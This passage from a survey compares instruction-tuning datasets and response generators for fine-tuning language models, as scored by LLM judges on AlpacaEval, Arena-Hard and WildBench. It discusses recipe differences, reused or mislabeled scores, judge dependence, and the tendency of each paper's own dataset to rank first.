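OpenEuroLLM's *JudgeArena* runs AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with any judge the user picks, including models running on the user's own computers. No company can withdraw a judge whose weights have been downloaded, so later researchers can repeat the evaluation exactly. The judge's agreement with human votes needs checking first, since Llama-3-70B did poorly as a judge on Arena-Hard.

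Changing the judge also requires a new regression for AlpacaEval's LC. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty terms γ(x) from the old GPT-4 Turbo judge's preferences across the whole leaderboard, and a new judge may find different requests hard for the reference model. Combining the new judge's verdicts with the old difficulty terms gives a score that is not the LC under either judge. Estimating the terms again requires the new judge's verdicts on many models besides the ones being compared.

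## Comparisons of public datasets as released

Most published comparisons take each dataset as its makers released it, with whatever size, response generator and filtering it happens to have.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

In 2023 Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve public datasets. They kept most datasets at their released size, between 15,000 and 210,000 examples, and cut two larger ones to 100,000. They scored the models on the first version of AlpacaEval and on five tests with fixed correct answers. The table shows which dataset did best on each test and how that dataset did on AlpacaEval.

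| Test | Best dataset | Score | Same dataset's AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | Flan V2 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM) | CoT | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | CoT | 41.9 | 6.0 |
| Questions in eleven languages (TydiQA) | SuperNI | 50.2 | 4.2 |
| Programming (Codex-Eval) | GPT4-Alpaca | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | ShareGPT | 70.5 | 70.5 |

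No dataset scored best on every benchmark, and three that won on some benchmarks, Flan V2, CoT and SuperNI, did very badly on AlpacaEval. These three adapt older academic language tasks, and their responses average 31 to 53 tokens, against 358 for ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues found that the win rate correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. The first AlpacaEval had no length correction, so part of ShareGPT's lead may come from the benchmark favoring long answers. But very short answers to open-ended requests are often worse, too.

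The model trained on a mixture of seven datasets had the best average over the six tests, 45.2 compared with 42.0 for the ShareGPT model. But it won only 56.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, 14 percentage points less than the ShareGPT model. A developer who looked only at win rates would have picked ShareGPT, even though training on it lowered the base model's multilingual score from 43.2 to 30.5. Later dataset papers have still mostly given the most weight to the judged benchmarks.

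### How Magpie draws instructions from a chat model

Magpie is the most influential of these later comparisons, because other teams have reused its list of rival datasets, its settings and sometimes its numbers. Its data come from a chat model, which reads a conversation as one stream of text with markers showing where each turn begins. In training, the model has seen many user messages follow the user marker, so when Xu and colleagues give it only that marker, it writes such a message, for instance a question about what materials to use for a nest, and stops when it produces the token that ends a message. Xu and colleagues then put the message back into the usual format and have the same model answer it.

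Repeating the first step gives different instructions because the model picks its tokens at random. Xu and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. Higher temperatures gave more varied and slightly harder instructions, but their rated quality was lower. They used greedy decoding for the responses. Writing a million instructions with Llama-3-70B-Instruct took 3.5 hours on four graphics processors, and answering them took 150 hours.

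Xu and colleagues found that this works even when users' messages are left out of the training loss, as they often are. They suggest that the model retains some memory of the instructions it saw.

The comparison used the first 300,000 pairs of Magpie-Air and of Magpie-Pro, plus a filtered version of each with 300,000 pairs. The filter for Magpie-Pro removes poor or repeated instructions and responses that a reward model scores low, then keeps the longest remaining responses.

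Over half of Magpie-Pro's instructions are requests for information, which is also the most common kind of request on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues found close matches in the Magpie data for at most 10 of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, including the one about the capital of Australia, and none for Arena-Hard. Ten requests can change an AlpacaEval win rate by at most 1.2 percentage points.

### Magpie's recipe and results

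Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for two passes with a batch size of 32 and a maximum sequence length of 8,192 tokens. The learning rate rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 100 updates and then fell along a cosine curve. On AlpacaEval, they used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which helps prevent loops by making tokens that have already appeared less likely.

The LC and WR in the table are against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

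| Training data | Conversations | LC | WR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (made with Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 100K | 7.21 | 5.18 | 4.0 |
| ShareGPT | 112K | 9.73 | 7.20 | 6.5 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143K | 8.52 | 6.25 | 5.1 |
| UltraChat | 208K | 8.29 | 5.44 | 3.6 |
| OpenHermes 1 | 243K | 9.94 | 6.27 | 4.4 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 326K | 9.91 | 7.94 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 652K | 14.62 | 10.58 | 8.7 |
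| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1M | 12.89 | 9.74 | 8.2 |
| GenQA | 6.47M | 9.05 | 7.11 | 3.0 |
| Magpie-Air, raw | 300K | 21.99 | 21.65 | 15.8 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300K | 22.66 | 23.99 | 14.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, raw | 300K | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300K | 25.08 | 29.47 | 18.9 |
| UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 208K + 64K | 18.36 | 17.33 | 14.8 |
| Magpie-Pro, then DPO on Magpie-Pro-DPO | 300K + 100K | 50.10 | 53.53 | 35.7 |
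| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (official) | over 10M | 22.92 | 22.57 | 20.6 |

All four Magpie sets score higher than all nine other datasets on both benchmarks. The smallest gap in length-controlled (LC) win rate, between raw Magpie-Pro and WildChat, is 7 points. The plain win rates have errors of 0.7 to 1.5 points, so chance in the judging can't explain a gap that large.

The order among the rivals is much less certain. ShareGPT, OpenHermes 1, Tulu V2 Mix and GenQA score within 0.9 points of each other on LC, and the two benchmarks rank the nine rivals somewhat differently, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75. GenQA, for example, is sixth on LC and last on Arena-Hard. Dataset size is a poor predictor of score, since ShareGPT scores higher than GenQA on both benchmarks with less than a fiftieth as many conversations.

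Xu and colleagues emphasise that the filtered Magpie-Pro model beats Meta's official Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval with 300,000 examples instead of more than ten million, though it is still slightly behind on Arena-Hard. The size comparison also leaves out that tuned models wrote the responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct for Magpie-Air and a larger model from the same family for Magpie-Pro. The filtered Magpie-Air model has an LC of 49.3% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers, about level with the model that wrote its training responses. This shows that a base model can pick up most of a tuned model's conversational ability from a relatively small set of its answers, but not that 300,000 examples could have replaced Meta's ten million if no tuned model had existed.

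The UltraChat row with DPO shows how much a later training stage can change the score. DPO on 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback raised the model's LC from 8.3% to 18.4%, higher than any rival dataset reached with SFT alone. The Magpie models score higher even without DPO, though filtered Magpie-Air leads by only 0.1 points on Arena-Hard. DPO also doubled the Magpie-Pro model's LC to 50.1%. The two DPO runs used different preference data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the SFT datasets.

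Not every model in the table comes from the same recipe. For UltraChat and its DPO version, Xu and colleagues followed an earlier study of preference optimization and appear to have used its models. Their results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published under the name Magpie-Align, list a Princeton model called "Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-DPO" with an Arena-Hard score of 14.8, the same as the DPO row.

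A batch of 32 may also contain far more than 32 conversations. Magpie-Align's settings for one model turn on sample packing, which joins several conversations into one training sequence. One pass over 300,000 two-turn conversations took about 1,390 updates, or about 216 conversations per update. If Xu and colleagues packed all the datasets this way, the number of updates depended on the number of tokens. Two passes would take roughly 520 updates for Evol-Instruct and 6,500 for WildChat, instead of 8,900 and 40,800 at 32 conversations per update. Some of the smaller datasets may have scored low partly because the model trained on them for so few updates.

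Xu and colleagues present their WildBench dataset comparison as a chart instead of a table. The model trained on Magpie-Pro beats those trained on the rival datasets in all five categories: reasoning and planning, creative tasks, coding, information seeking, and mathematics and data. Magpie-Align scores 39.3, but it had DPO after SFT on two-turn Magpie conversations. Its score isn't comparable with the 45.7 that Lin and colleagues list for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because a chart elsewhere in the Magpie paper gives 29.2 for that same model. The two Llama scores probably come from different versions of WildBench's scoring. On the chart's scale, Magpie-Align leads Llama-3-8B-Instruct by about ten points, but DPO may account for much of that.

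### Instruct-SkillMix

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) aimed for very few, very good examples in *Instruct-SkillMix*. They had GPT-4 Turbo list topics that users raise, the skills each topic calls for, and common types of request. For each example, they drew two skills and a request type at random and had GPT-4 Turbo write a request that needs both skills, along with a good answer. One pair of skills led to a teacher's request for a unit on American literature that also trains critical thinking. The 4,000 examples cost just under $600, about $150 per thousand, compared with $1.10 per thousand for Magpie-Pro.

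Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on these examples has an LC of 42.8% on AlpacaEval, higher than Claude 3 Opus (40.5%) and the official Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (39.3%). On WildBench, its WB-Reward against GPT-4 Turbo, computed without the length rule, is −36.9. This is better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (−46.3) but far below Claude 3 Opus (−21.2). When the base model was Gemma-2-9B, the official instruct version scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval and clearly higher on WildBench.

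Kaur and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Instruct-SkillMix and on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions with responses rewritten by GPT-4. The model trained on Alpaca had an LC of 8.6% and a WB-Reward of −80.5, while the one trained on Instruct-SkillMix had 36.7% and −29.3. They trained for several passes and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that did best on 100 held-out questions. Choosing the checkpoint this way helps a small dataset, because a model soon begins to memorise it.

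*Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a Llama-3-8B model trained on Instruct-SkillMix with an LC of 38.6% but an Arena-Hard score of only 12.8%, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3 Opus. The model's AlpacaEval answers average 4,058 characters, about twice the length of the reference answers. The 42.8% therefore doesn't mean that the model is as capable as Claude 3 Opus. Different snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the training responses, the reference answers and the verdicts.

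### Reference-Level Feedback

Mehri and colleagues built their own dataset, REFED, from LIMA, a collection of 1,000 carefully selected instruction-response pairs. They used GPT-4o mini to list the strengths of each instruction and response. The model then used the instructions' strengths to write new instructions, and the responses' strengths to improve its own answers to them. This produced 10,000 pairs for less than $20.

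Their main comparison starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so this experiment differs from the others. The first row shows the model before further training.

| Further training | Pairs | LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22.9 | 21.3 |
| Alpaca | 52K | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143K | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| UltraChat | 208K | 13.6 | 7.8 |
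| LIMA | 1K | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| Instruct-SkillMix | 4K | 43.3 | 25.2 |
| REFED | 10K | 44.0 | 35.9 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, Evol-Instruct or UltraChat made the model much worse. These datasets can be used to train a base model to answer requests, but a tuned model already does that, and training it on answers weaker than its own makes its answers more like them. The average length of its AlpacaEval answers fell from 2,181 characters to between 530 and 949.

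Mehri and colleagues also trained the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on REFED. It reached a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 29.6% on AlpacaEval and scored 12.7% on Arena-Hard. Starting from Meta's tuned version instead raised those scores by 14 and 23 points. REFED's 44.0% LC therefore comes from a tuned starting model, while Magpie-Pro's 25.1% comes from an untuned one. The 29.6% is a fairer comparison with Magpie-Pro, though Llama-3.1 is also a newer base model.

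The training schedules differed between datasets. Mehri and colleagues trained the REFED model for up to 15 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best LC on 100 held-out requests, but they used two passes and a smaller batch for large datasets such as Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. REFED's lead of 10.7 points over Instruct-SkillMix on Arena-Hard is more convincing than its lead of 0.7 points on LC, which is well within the errors of about 1.7 points.

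### WebR

In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the WebR dataset from ordinary web pages. For two thirds of the examples, a language model writes a request to rework a page, and the page and request together form the instruction. For the rest, the model guesses what request the page would answer, drafts its own answer, and corrects the draft with information from the page. WebR-Basic uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct and WebR-Pro uses GPT-4o mini. Each version has 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

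Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned all the models from the Llama-3-8B base model, which had an LC of 0.18% before fine-tuning. They made four passes over the data with a batch size of 128 and averaged the scores over five training runs, which few other dataset papers do. They also ran three older methods for turning web pages into instructions, using the same pages and the same Llama model. The best of these reached an LC of 11.8%, compared with 25.3% for WebR-Basic, which is strong evidence that WebR uses web pages better than they do.

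WebR's advantage over Magpie is smaller. A sample of 100,000 Magpie pairs gave an LC of 23.6% and an Arena-Hard score of 14.0%, compared with 25.3% and 16.5% for WebR-Basic. The overall gain of 16.65% that Jiang and colleagues report is relative. The average over their benchmarks rose four points, from 24.2 to 28.2. About three quarters of that rise comes from IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses meet constraints. The gain there makes sense because WebR's rewriting requests are full of constraints on length, style and format, but it is narrower than a general improvement.

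WebR-Pro scores 34.4% on AlpacaEval LC and 31.1% on Arena-Hard. Much of its lead over WebR-Basic probably comes from GPT-4o mini, since Magpie's scores also rise, to 32.6% and 28.0%, when GPT-4o mini answers its instructions.

### SynthQuestions

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, also began with web pages but added an imagined user. Given an abstract about thyroid samples, for example, a Llama model described a medical researcher who wants a better diagnostic test, then wrote the question the researcher would ask. The dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million instructions. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on it for three passes has an LC of 18.9% and an Arena-Hard score of 15.4%.

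Zhu and colleagues report that their dataset, SynthQuestions, gives the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval among models trained on open data. MAmmoTH2, a dataset of ten million examples, comes second with 18.5%, but it beats SynthQuestions on Arena-Hard by 16.6% to 15.4%. Their tables don't include Magpie, although most of the scores for rival datasets are identical to those in the Magpie paper. Filtered Magpie-Pro would have come first on both benchmarks, with 25.1% on AlpacaEval and 18.9% on Arena-Hard.

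One of the copied rows also has the wrong label. The main table lists OpenHermes 2.5 at 9.94% on LC and 4.4% on Arena-Hard, but these are Xu and colleagues' scores for the smaller OpenHermes 1. OpenHermes 2.5 scored 12.89% and 8.2%. With the correct figures, the winner would have been the same, but its lead over OpenHermes 2.5 would have been a third smaller.

The results were closer when Zhu and colleagues trained the rival models themselves. They took 100,000 examples from each of four datasets and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 base models on each sample. SynthQuestions led OpenHermes 2.5 by 17.3% to 16.1% on LC win rate with the 7-billion-parameter model. OpenHermes 2.5 led by 24.9% to 24.3% with the 14-billion-parameter model, though SynthQuestions had a much higher plain win rate.

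### PiKa

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, argue that the difficulty of instructions matters more than their number. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of specialists in fields such as medicine, engineering and law, and had it write a request each might make. For each request they generated several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. PiKa has 30,000 pairs, and its answers average more than 5,300 characters.

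The April 2026 revision of the PiKa paper uses GPT-4o as the main judge. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on PiKa has a length-controlled win rate of 32.8% on AlpacaEval and scores 33.5% on Arena-Hard. The same base model fine-tuned on filtered Magpie-Pro scores 24.1% and 23.9%, and the official Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 28.4% and 24.5%. PiKa's AlpacaEval lead over Magpie-Pro is 8.7 points with length control but only two points on the plain win rate, 30.6% to 28.6%.

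GPT-4o thus both wrote PiKa's instructions and judged the results. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. PiKa again had the highest LC, beating Magpie-Pro by 19.3% to 9.5% with GPT-5 and by 29.0% to 20.2% with GPT-4.1-mini, but Magpie-Pro had the higher plain win rate with GPT-4.1-mini. These checks make it less likely that PiKa won only because GPT-4o prefers its own style, but all three judges are OpenAI models.

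### One dataset, several scores

These papers test some of the same datasets, so we can check whether different teams get the same score from the same data. Each cell in the table gives the LC win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, then the Arena-Hard score. In every row except the last, the models are Llama-3-8B after SFT on the named dataset.

| Dataset | Xu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
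|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 8.29 / 3.6 | – | 8.29 / 3.6 | 6.70 / 3.6 |
| ShareGPT | 9.73 / 6.5 | 9.89 / 6.5 | 9.13 / 4.8 | 6.98 / 6.9 |
| Evol-Instruct | 8.52 / 5.1 | 7.19 / 5.6 | 8.52 / 5.1 | – |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 9.91 / 5.4 | 9.91 / 5.4 | 9.91 / 8.7 | 10.95 / 6.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 12.89 / 8.2 | 12.89 / 8.2 | 9.94 / 4.4 | 12.40 / 7.7 |
| WildChat | 14.62 / 8.7 | 14.62 / 8.7 | 14.62 / 8.7 | 14.75 / 11.7 |
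| Magpie-Pro | 25.08 / 18.9 | 23.62 / 14.0 | – | 24.06 / 23.9 |
| Official Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 / 20.6 | – | 22.92 / 20.6 | 28.36 / 24.5 |

Much of the agreement isn't independent, because Zhu and colleagues evaluated only ShareGPT themselves and took their scores for the other public datasets from earlier work. Their Arena-Hard score of 8.7 for Tulu V2 Mix is probably a mistake, since Xu and colleagues report 5.4 for that dataset and 8.7 for WildChat.

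Jiang and colleagues' LC scores for Tulu V2 Mix, OpenHermes 2.5 and WildChat match those in the Magpie paper to the second decimal, even though their setup uses twice as many passes, a different batch size and an average over five runs. They don't say that they reused any scores, but three such matches are very unlikely to be chance, so these scores probably come from the Magpie paper too. If so, comparing WebR with these datasets mixes the effect of the data with the effect of a different recipe.

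ShareGPT is a better test. Three teams that used the same type of judge but different recipes got LC scores of 9.1%, 9.7% and 9.9%. For Evol-Instruct, Xu and colleagues' score differs from Jiang and colleagues' by 1.3 points. UltraChat's scores in the GenQA and Magpie papers differ by 1.8 points, and Zhu and colleagues list it at 6.2% in a second table, two points below the figure in their main results. Differences in recipe, dataset version and decoding therefore seem to change these scores by one or two points.

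The same team can report different AlpacaEval scores for what seems to be the same model. Xu and colleagues' paper gives UltraChat with DPO a length-controlled win rate of 18.4% and a plain win rate of 17.3%, while Magpie-Align lists 17.7% and 15.3%. The Arena-Hard scores are identical, so a likely cause is the decoding settings on AlpacaEval, which developers may choose.

From Magpie-Pro, Jiang and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, while Xu and Yin and their colleagues used 300,000 filtered pairs. Xu and colleagues also trained a model on 100,000 filtered pairs, which scored 20.5% on AlpacaEval LC and 17.2% on Arena-Hard. Jiang and colleagues' model scored three points higher than that model on AlpacaEval and three points lower on Arena-Hard, so changing the recipe and the selection of pairs doesn't necessarily move both scores in the same direction.

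The official Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows the effect of the judge most clearly, because nobody retrained it. Its LC was 22.9% with GPT-4 Turbo, 28.4% with GPT-4o, 25.4% with GPT-4.1-mini and 16.0% with GPT-5, though decoding settings may account for some of the differences. Magpie-Pro beats the official model by 2.2 points in the Magpie paper, but loses by 4.3 to 6.4 points with the three newer judges. A headline claim of the Magpie paper therefore depends on the judge. The newer LC scores also call for some caution if Yin and colleagues kept the old judge's difficulty terms.

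The gap between Magpie-Pro and the older datasets is much more stable. Magpie-Pro leads WildChat, the strongest of them, by 10.5 LC points in Xu and colleagues' table, 9.0 in Jiang and colleagues' and 9.3 in Yin and colleagues'. The last figure is the strongest evidence, because Yin and colleagues used a different judge and had no reason to favor Magpie, the main rival to their own dataset. The order below WildChat and OpenHermes 2.5 is less reliable. For example, of the seven older datasets that appear in both Xu and colleagues' table and Yin and colleagues', Self-Instruct ranks last in Xu's and fourth in Yin's.

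### The authors' own dataset usually wins

In all six dataset papers, the paper's own dataset had the highest length-controlled win rate among the SFT datasets. The ranks below are from each paper's main comparison with other datasets.

| Study | Own dataset | LC rank | Arena-Hard rank | Rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Magpie | 1 | 1 | mostly own training runs |
| Kaur and colleagues | Instruct-SkillMix | 1 | – | own runs on Alpaca |
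| Mehri and colleagues | REFED | 1 | 1 | own runs, with fewer passes for large datasets |
| Jiang and colleagues | WebR | 1 | 1 | own runs, some scores probably reused |
| Zhu and colleagues | SynthQuestions | 1 | 2 | mostly reused |
| Yin and colleagues | PiKa | 1 | 1 | own runs, newer judge |

This would be very unlikely if the new datasets were no better than their rivals and every result were published. But teams seldom write a paper about a dataset that loses, and they can adjust their method and training settings until it wins, while rarely putting the same effort into a rival. Mehri and colleagues chose the best of many checkpoints for REFED, which can raise a score by several points.

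The choice of comparison datasets matters at least as much. In Xu and colleagues' table, GenQA still scores higher than Evol-Instruct and UltraChat on LC, which supports Chen and colleagues' original finding. But Xu and colleagues also included WildChat, two versions of OpenHermes, Tulu V2 Mix and ShareGPT, and all five scored higher than GenQA. GenQA's first place in the original comparison therefore depended on how few datasets it was compared with.

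Newer datasets also have the advantage that their responses can come from newer models. Most of the datasets they are compared with in the 2025 papers have responses from ChatGPT or older models, while PiKa, REFED and WebR-Pro could use GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by having GPT-4o mini answer 100,000 instructions from older datasets. The model fine-tuned on these answers had an LC of 30.4%, five points above WebR-Basic and at least twice the LC of any older dataset in their table with its original responses.

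A dataset's most informative scores come from papers by people who didn't create it. Magpie came close to WebR-Basic in Jiang and colleagues' comparison and scored well above the older datasets in Yin and colleagues'. In Mehri and colleagues' tests, Instruct-SkillMix nearly matched REFED on AlpacaEval but scored well below it on Arena-Hard.

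## Experiments that vary the source model

A released dataset's score reflects the combined effect of its instructions and its answers. Some experiments separate the two effects by changing either the instructions or the answers and keeping the other fixed.

### Magpie with another model's answers

Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote and answered the 300,000 instructions in filtered Magpie-Air. Xu and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer the same instructions. They describe it as comparable to the Llama model or slightly weaker. They fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on each set of answers. The table also includes WildChat, which had the highest LC of the rival SFT datasets.

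| Instructions | Answers | LC | WR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.66 | 23.99 | 14.9 |
| Magpie-Air | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 15.01 | 15.60 | 13.7 |
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 14.62 | 10.58 | 8.7 |

Xu and colleagues call the loss slight and conclude that Magpie's success depends little on the response generator. The Arena-Hard scores support this conclusion, since Magpie-Air's lead over WildChat only shrinks from 6.2 points to 5.0 when Llama no longer writes the answers. But the conclusion doesn't fit the LC scores, where the lead shrinks from 8.0 points to 0.4, well within the sampling error of about one point.

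They also state that the Qwen version still outperforms all the baselines. It does beat the nine rival SFT datasets, though only narrowly on LC, but the baselines also include UltraChat followed by DPO, which beats the Qwen version on all three measures.

The swap put Qwen at a small disadvantage, because only Llama's answers had been selected for reward and length. To build the filtered set, Xu and colleagues kept instructions for which Llama's answer got a higher reward than the base model's, then chose those with the longest Llama answers. But the unfiltered Magpie-Air, with Llama's answers, had an LC of 22.0%, so the filter probably explains less than a point of the drop.

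A stronger response generator can also raise the score. In Jiang and colleagues' WebR comparison, Magpie-Pro's Arena-Hard score doubled when GPT-4o mini answered its instructions, so that benchmark can be sensitive to which model writes the answers.

### Other instructions with the same model's answers

Xu and colleagues instead kept the source model fixed and varied the method, comparing Magpie with Self-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all 100,000 pairs in each set. Fine-tuning on the Self-Instruct pairs gave an LC of 7.2% and an Arena-Hard score of 4.0%, compared with 20.2% and 15.7% for the Magpie pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's instructions, which tend to copy the format of the human-written examples it starts from.

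The answers may differ too, even though one model wrote them all. In the original Self-Instruct procedure, the model writes an answer by continuing a list of worked examples, many of them short. In Magpie, it answers in its normal chat format. Xu and colleagues followed the official Self-Instruct setup, so they probably kept the worked examples, and the scores suggest that they did. Length control raises the Self-Instruct model's win rate from 5.2% to 7.2%, as it does for models with short answers, and lowers the Magpie model's from 21.3% to 20.2%. The remaining 13-point gap therefore probably reflects both better instructions and fuller answers. To measure the effect of the instructions alone, Xu and colleagues would have needed Llama to answer the Self-Instruct requests in chat format.

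Jiang and colleagues' results come closer to that test. With each dataset's original answers, Magpie led the best older dataset by nine points in length-controlled win rate. When GPT-4o mini answered both Magpie's instructions and those from older datasets, Magpie led by about two points. Magpie's instructions still look better, but most of its lead seems to come from the models that wrote the original answers.

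### Twenty response generators

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu and colleagues compared response generators on a much larger scale. They had 19 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families answer the same 100,000 Magpie instructions, then fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers, producing 95 fine-tuned models. They also tested a twentieth generator, GPT-4, on a second set of 100,000 instructions with one base model.

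They scored each fine-tuned model by the average of its LC and Arena-Hard win rate. In several model families, fine-tuning on a larger generator's data gave a lower score than fine-tuning on a smaller one's. They call this the "Larger Models' Paradox". The table shows the pairs they highlight, with the smaller generator's lead averaged over the five base models.

| Smaller generator | Larger generator | Smaller one's average lead | Base models on which it led |
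|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small (7B) | Phi-3-Medium (14B) | 1.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 1.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | 1.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | 0.2 | 4 of 5 |

To see how much of this could be chance, Xu and colleagues trained one base model on four random samples of 80,000 instructions. Its average score had a standard deviation of 0.4 across the samples. The Phi-3 and Qwen2 results are consistent enough to believe. The Llama-3.1 gap is too small to show that the 70-billion-parameter model is the better generator, but it does show that the model almost six times larger brought no clear benefit.

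The paradox also doesn't always hold. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the largest model in its family, was the best or second-best of the nineteen generators for every base model. The smallest generator, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, was the worst for four of the five and second-worst for the other. When Xu and colleagues repeated part of the test with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, Gemma-2-27B roughly caught up with Gemma-2-9B, finishing 0.7 points behind on LC and two points ahead on Arena-Hard. This fits their suggestion that a small base model has trouble learning from a very capable generator.

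The test of GPT-4 used instructions from four public datasets, including WildChat, and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B as the base model. GPT-4 came last of the seven generators on both benchmarks, with an AlpacaEval LC of 6.6% and an Arena-Hard score of 4.8%. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 13.5% and 10.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges liked GPT-4's answers less because they were shorter. Length can't be the whole explanation, since AlpacaEval's length correction raised the GPT-4 model's win rate only from 5.7% to 6.6%. The "GPT-4" answers also came from a mixture of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the result doesn't rank either model on its own.

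The choice of generator affects the LC more than the choice among one generator's answers. Gemma-2-9B wrote five answers to each instruction, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Training on the best answers gave an LC of 15.9%, and training on the worst gave 13.0%. With the same base model and instructions, the LC ranged from 2.0% to 17.8% across generators.

### What a fine-tuned model copies

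The instructions in these tests came mostly from Magpie, but Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, used real people's requests from WildChat. They had more than 50 open models answer the requests. For each of six of these models, they then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for one pass on 250,000 of the model's conversations. The judge was GPT-4o mini, so the AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable with those in other papers. The last two columns show scores on IFEval, which checks constraints such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A program can mark both tests.

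| Response generator | AlpacaEval LC | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |

The LC varied threefold when different models answered the same requests. WildChat's 14.6% in the Magpie paper therefore partly reflects GPT-3.5, which wrote 76% of the answers in the original WildChat.

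The choice of generator hardly affected knowledge, with all the MMLU-Pro scores within four points of one another. Training on data from Command R+, the largest generator, gave the lowest AlpacaEval score but the second-highest MMLU-Pro score. A generator's own strengths did not reliably carry over to the models trained on its data. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are about level on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, but the models trained on their data score 16 points apart.

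Style did carry over from the source model to the trained model. This time, Feuer and Hegde trained each model on 500,000 conversations and compared the formatting of answers to 80 questions from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark. The model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's answers used bold text 808 times, close to Qwen's own 741. The model trained on Llama-3.3-70B's answers used it 331 times, compared with Llama's own 406. The Qwen-trained model also wrote almost five times as many third-level headings as the Llama-trained one, though its answers were only 6% longer. AlpacaEval's length correction therefore can't do much to correct for the difference in formatting between these two models.

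The judge's comments show that copying a generator's style helped the small models but did not give them the generator's knowledge. The judge called the Qwen-trained model's answers comprehensive and detailed more often than the Llama-trained model's, and when Feuer and Hegde read a sample, they often agreed with its choices. But Llama-3.3-70B's own answers beat those of the Qwen-trained model overall. On five questions, the judge preferred the Qwen-trained model's answer to the Llama-trained model's, but preferred Llama-3.3-70B's own answer to both. In four of those cases, it gave factual accuracy as a key reason.

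Mixing answers from two generators didn't help. Training on 500,000 conversations, half from Qwen2.5-72B and half from Llama-3.3-70B, gave an LC win rate of 39.9%, slightly below the 41.7% from Qwen alone. Feuer and Hegde conclude that developers should look for the best generator instead of using a variety of them.

### Generators from the same family

A response generator can suit one base model better than another. Feuer and Hegde tested this with two base models and the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba made from them. The table gives the LC of each combination.

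| Base model | Answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.9 | 27.1 |

Each base model did better with answers from its own chat version, so a difference in generator quality alone cannot explain the results. The matched pairs averaged 24.1% and the mismatched pairs 16.6%, a difference of about 7.5 points. Magpie-Air lost almost the same amount, 7.7 points, on a Llama base model when Qwen2-7B-Instruct replaced Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator. That loss may reflect a poorer match between generator and base model more than poorer answers. On a Qwen base model, the same swap might have raised the score.

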